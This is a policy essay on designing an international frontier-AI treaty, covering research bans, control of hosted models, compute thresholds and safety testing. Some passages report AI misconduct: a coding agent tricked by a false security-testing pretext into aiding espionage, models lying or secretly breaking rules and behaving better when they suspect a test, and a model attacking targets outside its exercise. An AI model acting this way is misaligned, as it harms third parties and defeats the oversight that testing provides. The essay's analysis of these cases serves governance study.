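The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an agreement that goes much further. It would restrict the research itself, because better methods weaken any limit on training compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and researchers halve the requirement every year. After three years the same model takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a limit that once ruled it out by a wide margin may now allow it.

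*Article VIII*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, lists five kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient
- ways to train models on scattered computers or consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

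An international body would classify each research activity as controlled or banned, and could change these classifications as the science changed. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the body review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

*Article IX*, from the same If Anyone Builds It draft, deals with enforcement. Each party would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. International checks could include interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring where people who once did restricted research live and work.

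The ban on teaching and publishing is the hardest part to reconcile with scientific freedom. The draft's notes cite the American "born secret" doctrine, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information was published elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech.

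Nuclear secrecy is also an easier case than AI, because the people who designed bombs mostly worked for governments, whereas universities all over the world teach machine learning. Cryptography is a closer comparison. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and how the government gave up most of the controls by 2000.

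The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to limit publication for national security, if the limits are set out in law and necessary. MIRI's list, as it stands, would be hard to justify under that standard. It could cover a student who finds a way to train a model with less electricity, and the international body could move her work from controlled to banned while she was doing it. The draft would let her ask the body where the boundary lay, but she would be asking permission to think about an ordinary engineering problem.

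The Covenant also protects the right to leave any country, again with exceptions for national security. MIRI's draft doesn't forbid researchers to emigrate, but it allows officials to track people for work that was legal when they did it. If half of those people are foreign nationals, many will go home to countries whose governments may not co-operate.

The International Science and Technology Center is a gentler precedent. It grew out of a 1991 American programme to secure Soviet weapons, and it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar offer to AI researchers would be expensive because frontier developers pay high salaries, but it would give researchers a reason to stay in touch with the authorities.

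MIRI's best argument on enforceability is that controls may need to cover only a small number of people. The notes to Article IX cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Officials could keep track of 150 people, but Luan was describing whom he would trust to use such a budget well, and many more people could contribute to such a project or learn to lead one.

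Detecting violations is a larger problem. Inspectors can read conference papers and course lists, so they could fairly easily enforce a ban on publishing and teaching at universities. Enforcing it would be much harder inside companies that already keep their methods secret. The ban could stop the research that outsiders can see, while secret research continued with fewer people able to understand it.

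Research that needs enormous computers is easier to find because somebody has to build and power them. Research into training AI on scattered or consumer hardware is therefore the most awkward item on MIRI's list. Parties have good reason to restrict it, since success would let developers avoid controls on large data centres. But a small team can do the early experiments on a few ordinary machines, which inspectors would have little chance of finding.

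## Can a country control access to a model served from abroad?

When someone in Nairobi asks a hosted model a question, their software sends the text to the provider's servers, which may be in Virginia, along with a key that identifies the account. The servers check the key, run the text through filters, pass it to the model and send back the answer. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so the 1.05-terabyte model in the previous section is as large as 175 million such answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

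The provider of a hosted model keeps the control that a publisher of open weights gives up. It can see which account sent a request, who pays for the account, roughly where the request came from and what it contains. It can limit each customer's use, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone. A government with authority over the provider can order it to do any of these things.

### Three governments

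Up to three governments have some control over a hosted model: the provider's, the one where the servers stand, and the user's.

The provider's government has the most power, because an order to the company covers its servers in every country. But the government can only restrict users as accurately as the provider can identify them. A reseller may sell access to customers the provider never deals with. Other companies build the model into their own products, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee may then use a restricted model through an internal tool or an agent. Users can also give false details or connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

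In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group used ordinary commercial accounts and got the agent to cooperate by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

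The country hosting the servers can order the data centre to disconnect them. But if the provider has copies of the model in other countries, it can send requests there instead, and the host country mainly loses some business. The host country's power matters more when the provider is based outside the treaty countries but needs computers inside them.

A government can forbid a foreign provider to offer its service, block the provider's internet address, or forbid local companies to buy from it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and reopened it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and age checks. During the closure, Italians could still reach it through a VPN. Bans like this work better on banks and hospitals, which are audited and can lose their licences, than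 on private individuals.

### The order of 12 June

The United States used its power over a provider, Anthropic, in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about both models from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

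Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes from a copy of the letter. Under its terms, Anthropic had to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

Within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter allowed Anthropic to serve an American in Boston but not a French colleague there on a work visa. The two might share an internet connection and a company account, and payment cards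 don't show citizenship.

Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because Anthropic had the duty to comply, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. The order also took Mythos 5 away from about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries that, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, had been using it to look for security flaws in systems such as energy, water and health care.

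The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find.

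Each side had an interest in its own account being believed, and outsiders had no technical finding from the government to check. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

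Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the models were unavailable for 18 days and blames the lack of a standard American process for judging such risks. The government had decided without a published test whether a system already in use was admissible.

### Is an answer an export?

It is unclear whether American law allowed the order. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

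Rozenshtein separates three things the department might have been trying to control. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and almost none of its users. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but that would hardly justify blocking harmless questions. The letter restricted the third, access to the running model, which has the weakest basis in export law.

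Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked it. The bill was still pending in June.

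The government's best reply is probably that access lets rivals copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't count as an export under that rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

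A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. A treaty could avoid it by naming hosted access separately. If drafters borrowed the word "export" from existing law, each party might interpret it differently.

### The allies' reaction

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France. Newsday (2026) reported that French president Emmanuel Macron welcomed America's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case co-operation failed. Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, shared his concern that Washington could cut countries off on its own.

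The G7 leaders discussed a way around the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing three unnamed diplomatic sources, describes a possible scheme that would exempt a limited number of partners, either countries or companies. A diplomat told Reuters that delegates had raised the idea with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) also reports that Macron led talks on the idea.

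The G7 did not adopt the scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The US government itself chose the "trusted partners" in Lutnick's letter nine days later. Anthropic said at the time that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which was not what Macron had asked for.

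IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that the order was aimed at Europe. It thinks the government wanted to deal with a safety problem and that export control was probably the only legal tool available. This seems the more likely explanation, since the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France. But a hospital in Lyon loses its security tool whatever the motive.

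Countries that want to avoid this have few alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that builds a data centre at home may still depend on American chips or software to run it.

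Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The analogy is limited because a navigation system can serve for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within months. A country that copied Europe's approach would have to keep paying for new models.

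Unreliable service would also hurt American companies, because much of their revenue comes from abroad. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could disappear at any moment. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that poorer countries in particular will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If so, frequent cut-offs would move users to systems that no provider can switch off.

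### Renting a data centre abroad

A developer can train a model on rented chips in a country where it has no office or staff. It opens an account with a cloud company, uploads its code and data, and runs the training there. When training ends, it downloads the weights and closes the account.

Many companies could afford to rent enough chips to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An advanced chip might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $21 million, not counting failed runs and experiments.

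Renting chips also weakens controls on selling them. A Chinese developer that can't buy NVIDIA's best chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia and use them remotely, so the chips never leave the country. The Commerce Department has traditionally not considered this kind of remote use an export. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap as well.

Governments can ask cloud companies to find out who their customers are, much as banks must. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule's AI reporting requirement was based on.

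The Commerce Department took a narrower approach in May 2025, issuing guidance that may trigger licence requirements for AI-related transactions, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Under the guidance, a cloud company may need a licence if it knows that a customer headquartered in China will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This gives companies an incentive to know less about their customers.

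A newly registered company in a third country could get around even a strict identification rule by hiding its real owner. Cloud companies would have to ask who owns and funds each customer, and ask again as its order grows. Requests for 10,000 chips for a month are rare enough for a person to investigate each one, unlike the millions of ordinary accounts on a hosted model.

### Chips and power stations

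The computers that train frontier models are much harder to hide or move than the models themselves. At the same speed per chip as before, 100,000 chips would need 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. The 16 chips on which a user ran Kimi K3 would need about 495 years.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3–5 billion and draws 130–180 megawatts of electricity, roughly what 110,000 to 150,000 American homes use on average. Power lines and cooling take years to build. In one of NVIDIA's current designs, 72 chips fill a rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the cluster would need nearly 1,400 racks. Smugglers can move boxes of chips, but the buyer still has to gather many of them in one place and find a power supply.

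Very few companies can make the chips. NVIDIA designs most of them in California, and TSMC manufactures its most advanced ones mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a company in the Netherlands, for the lithography machines that print the circuits. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can control much of this trade without other countries' agreement. But to restrict China's ability to make its own chips, it needed the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, which introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

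The American rules began with China in October 2022 and became stricter several times over the next two years, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The January 2025 rule that covered model weights would also have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the computing power that most countries could import. The Trump administration dropped that rule, but the restrictions on China remained.

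In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules for China as well. It now reviews case by case applications to sell chips about as powerful as NVIDIA's H200, which it previously presumed it would refuse. Sales of any such chip to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips first. The department still presumes it will refuse licences for NVIDIA's more powerful Blackwell chips.

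The US government has also used chips to obtain promises from friendly countries. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on co-operation with China in return for a framework to build a five-gigawatt AI campus. Such a deal can include security rules, customer checks or a ban on certain tenants, and the buyer has a reason to comply as long as it wants more chips.

Chip controls are slow, however. They affect what a country can train next year, whereas an order to a provider can end access the same evening. Buyers keep the chips they already have, which can stay useful for years. China is also developing its own chips, and every cut in supply gives its government another reason to fund that work. Governments would also need a way to check what chips are used for, because a data centre that trains a frontier model may look much like one that serves customers.

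### Alone or by agreement

The United States can switch off any model that an American company hosts, and China can presumably do the same with Chinese services. Any government can also ban businesses on its territory from using a particular hosted model. None of this requires a treaty, though if a small country bans a popular model, the provider may leave.

A country needs the agreement of others once a foreign company offers a similar model. If the US government had kept Fable 5 off the market for good, users abroad could eventually have gone to a Chinese provider. An agreement to withhold hosted models would at first need only the few states with frontier developers, above all the United States and China.

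A treaty requiring cloud providers to check their customers would need more members, because developers can rent computing power in any country with enough chips. The United States could extend these checks to many countries without a treaty by making them a condition of selling its chips. But this would depend on American policy, which the government reversed within four months in 2025, and it would not cover data centres that use Chinese chips.

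The allies' request at Evian is the hardest to meet without a treaty, because no other government can force the United States to keep a model available. A treaty could require a provider's home country to give notice and reasons before it cuts off other parties, to leave hospitals and power companies connected where it safely can, and to review the decision by a fixed deadline. The United States would give up some freedom to act and would probably want something in return, such as the parties' promise to refuse the same dangerous models.

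## Which systems would the treaty apply to, and what would they have to show?

Before states could promise to refuse the same dangerous models, they would have to agree on which models to examine, because no agency could examine them all. A treaty therefore needs a trigger, a criterion that determines which systems its rules cover. The main candidates are the compute used in training, the model's measured abilities and the size of its developer.

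### Training compute

Most proposals for an international agreement use training compute to decide which systems are covered. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, and the chips they need are hard to hide. Developers can also estimate the compute before training starts, as Bullock and colleagues (2024) note in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so the rule can apply before there is a model to test.

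The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of up to 10,000. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists thresholds of 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10²³ (Tolga Bilge), 10²⁴ (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for rented data centres, one advanced chip would reach 10²¹ FLOP in 29 days for about $2,100, so an agency using that threshold would have to supervise student projects.

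Some proposals add higher tiers. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban anyone from training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Developers have already passed that ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, 18 times the ceiling.

Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run after a crash. If a model keeps learning while people use it, it is unclear when training ends. Parties that answered these questions differently could disagree about whether the same model was covered, and developers would prefer whichever method kept them below the threshold.

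Outsiders can't easily check the figure either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that existing thresholds rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold, since the actual figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

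### How a fixed threshold ages

Over time, a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models, because developers can afford larger training runs. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this growth by projecting the total compute that developers would use and dividing it among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. For the end of 2028, their 90% intervals were 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81.

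It is too early to say whether their forecast was right. Epoch AI has counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it can't rule out, but the newest on its list date from about mid-2025. Two have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls one of those speculative. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. That fits the forecast, but it is also an expectation.

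Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 in its more extreme scenarios) and 235 by 2030. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it would be about 118 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence.

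The opposite problem, which MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to prevent, is that better training methods let dangerous models fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today. If the requirement falls to a third each year, after three years the ability will take 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the requirement falls to a sixth each year, it will take 10²⁵ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the earlier prices, renting the chips would then cost about $770,000 in the slower case and $96,000 in the faster one, down from $21 million today.

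The rate at which algorithmic progress reduces the compute a model needs is known only roughly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. At those rates, performance that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 6.8 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. These estimates are based on how well models predict text, and skill at hacking or biology may improve at a different rate.

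Since then, developers have found ways to improve models without much more training compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before it answers, and usually does better when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also cite an OpenAI researcher who compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That figure comes from a remark in a talk rather than a measurement, but even a much smaller gain would matter for a treaty based on training compute alone.

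Parties could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a manageable number for a regulator. But a relative threshold rises as the largest runs grow, while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. If the threshold quadruples each year and the compute needed falls by two-thirds, after three years a model with that ability could require about 1/1,700 of the threshold compute. A relative threshold is therefore a good way to find the newest risks, but parties would need another way to catch older ones.

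### What the model can do

A capability trigger covers any model that can do certain dangerous things, however little compute was used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, contained a definition of this kind. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to create weapons of mass destruction, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control by deception. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was more general and would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

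Defining the treaty's scope by dangerous abilities is closest to what states care about, but a regulator can't apply that test before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that these abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which ones matter. They also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the rules, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

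Parties could remove most of that incentive by making everyone above a low compute threshold run the same tests. Any further rules would then depend on the test results rather than on compute. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with compute as a first filter and national AI safety institutes setting the threshold and able to add other measures.

### Who built it

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than individual models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks because they think a frontier model is more like a financial product than a drug. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker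 does next.

Rules for developers can cover things that rules for models miss, such as how a company guards its secret methods, screens its staff, or combines many small models into one system. They also avoid having to define when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer-based rule could have covered OpenAI's in-house use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, without anyone having to decide whether that model was a finished product.

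A company could try to avoid such a rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. They worry more about dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers, and admit they have no very good answer to that.

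Their proposal was for the United States, and the spending test would be harder to apply under a treaty. A billion dollars pays for more engineers in some countries than in others, and a government laboratory may not publish accounts. A developer that starts from somebody else's open weights may need to spend very little. California's revenue test does not cover a well-funded laboratory that has no revenue because it has nothing to sell.

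Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed rule that would probably suit a treaty better. Any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have duties covering everything it does. Parties wouldn't have to compare accounts across currencies, and the rule would also cover the company's smaller models. The treaty would still need a capability test for dangerous models from small developers, including models built on published weights.

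### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions on who bears the burden of proof once the rules apply to a system. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests whose results would persuade them and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil think the developer should have to show that the model is safe, as in other high-risk industries. Ideally, the developer would prove that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this yet.

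The choice matters a lot because the available evidence is weak. AISI has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. If a treaty demanded full proof of safety, an honest regulator would have to refuse every model the treaty covered. If the regulator instead had to prove danger, most models would get through, including some that nobody had tested well. The workable options are in between. For example, a developer might have to show that it has tested for particular dangers, that the remaining risk is below an agreed level, and that it can withdraw the system if its assessment turns out to be wrong.

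The core of the evidence would be dangerous-capability tests, in which the model attempts tasks that stand in for harmful ones. Testers can let it attack a simulated computer network, but they can't let it make a pathogen, so in biology they ask it expert questions or measure how much it helps novices with parts of the work. They also have to get the model's best performance, because a criminal who spends longer on it may get more out of it than they did. Rewording the prompts can change the results significantly.

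Developers know how to get good results from their models, but they have an interest in not finding problems. Scholefield and colleagues describe a system in which accredited private evaluators would run routine tests through ordinary access. Public bodies with security clearance would test for the most serious risks, with access to the model's inner workings. British and American government testers have already worked together in this way to test OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

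A regulator could ask the developer to combine all its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, have published a template safety case for hacking risks. The developer identifies how an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks to represent each route, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to make it succeed. Because the argument is in steps, a reviewer can identify exactly where it is weak, for example if the test tasks are easier than real attacks.

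This kind of safety case only works while the model is bad at the task. Once the model starts to succeed, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the ability, which is much harder to show. By comparison, the American nuclear regulator has a numerical goal that serious damage to a reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that frequency partly because pumps and valves have failure records, which a new AI model lacks.

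The developer would also have to show that it can protect the weights, because someone who stole them could run the model without the conditions attached to its approval. Inspectors could test the developer's security and review its emergency plans. Scholefield and colleagues suggest also assessing safety culture, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff. Interviews might reveal that engineers are afraid to report a bad test result, though they can't show that a model is safe.

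### From a test result to a decision

Companies already have rules that link test results to decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine describe conditions for stopping a release, and eight describe conditions for stopping development.

OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI will not release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development. But each company chooses its own levels and can change them. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR examined.

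A treaty could use the same logic with common limits. Testers would first measure what the model can do without its safeguards. If it stayed below the limit for each danger, the regulator could admit it with only basic duties, such as reporting incidents. If it exceeded a limit, the testers would test its safeguards. The regulator could then admit the model with conditions, perhaps allowing only hosted access for identified customers and requiring monitoring and stronger protection of the weights. It would refuse the model if testers kept getting past the safeguards or the developer couldn't secure the weights.

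Open-weight models would have fewer routes to approval, because most of these conditions have no effect once the weights are public. A regulator would have to judge an open model almost entirely by what it can do without safeguards.

A developer could seek permission to train a model by submitting test results from its previous model and its plans for compute and security. Scholefield and colleagues propose further tests at agreed intervals during training. If the safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Their proposed treaty would ideally also apply to military models, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

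### Can the tests bear this weight?

A handful of attempts can't reliably show whether a model is above or below a limit. If a treaty had set the limit for the simulated network attack at a 30% success rate, Kimi K3 would have passed with one success in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models would have failed with six or seven. But one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The testers could be fairly confident that the closed models were better at the task, but not that every model's true rate was on the same side of the limit as its test result.

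Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service that handled 10 million similar tasks a day might then fail 30,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even that assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

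Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so their test results may not show how they behave in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment on this problem. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, the rate of covert actions fell after the training from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

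In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of this, the more aware models took fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected they were being tested. The experiment doesn't show how much, and the scenarios were artificial, but models that behave better when they suspect a test are a serious problem for a treaty that relies on test results.

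Other tests have become too easy. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its current set of tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If a treaty required extra safeguards for models that could complete 40-hour tasks, a regulator couldn't use METR's current tests to identify them. Building longer tasks is slow and expensive because skilled people have to do them first.

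AISI's 2026 results are more encouraging about what tests can find. In September it reported testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would want to know about a difference that large before release, but because the filters were off, the results don't show how the public version would behave.

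Tests are better grounds for refusing a model than for approving it. A model that carries out a dangerous attack in a well-run test clearly has the ability to do so, but one that doesn't may still have the ability and just not have used it. Approval should therefore probably be conditional even when the results are good, and the regulator should be able to withdraw it when new evidence appears.

Testing carries its own risks, as the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal showed. Containment standards for tests would have to apply before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous, which is another reason not to rely on a capability trigger alone.

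## Which subjects would the treaty cover, and which would it leave to states?

Containment standards, training limits and release tests are obvious subjects for a treaty on frontier AI. Governments may also want it to cover chips, accidents, armed forces, jobs or copyright. Each extra subject gives some government another reason not to join, so negotiators need good grounds for including it.

### When a subject needs other countries

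*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas against four reasons for states to make rules together: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to escape strict rules, differences in states' capacity to regulate, and the cost of incompatible standards.

The harm from the Medicare break-in crossed borders, since Australia suffered from a decision made inside an American company. In her Sonntagsblatt interview, Vöneky argues that human rights law obliges states to reduce massive risks, even unlikely ones, because they must protect the right to life as well as respect it. But a government can do little alone about a risk that arises abroad.

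Strict rules also hurt a state more when its rivals don't share them. United Nations University warns that companies will exploit gaps between national rules and that governments may weaken their own rules in response. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, a developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. A government that stops only its own developers therefore accepts all the losses of a pause in exchange for a short delay.

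Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If each government prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too, a treaty mainly has to reassure each that the other is complying, and inspections might be enough. If each would rather race while the other holds back, the treaty also needs penalties.

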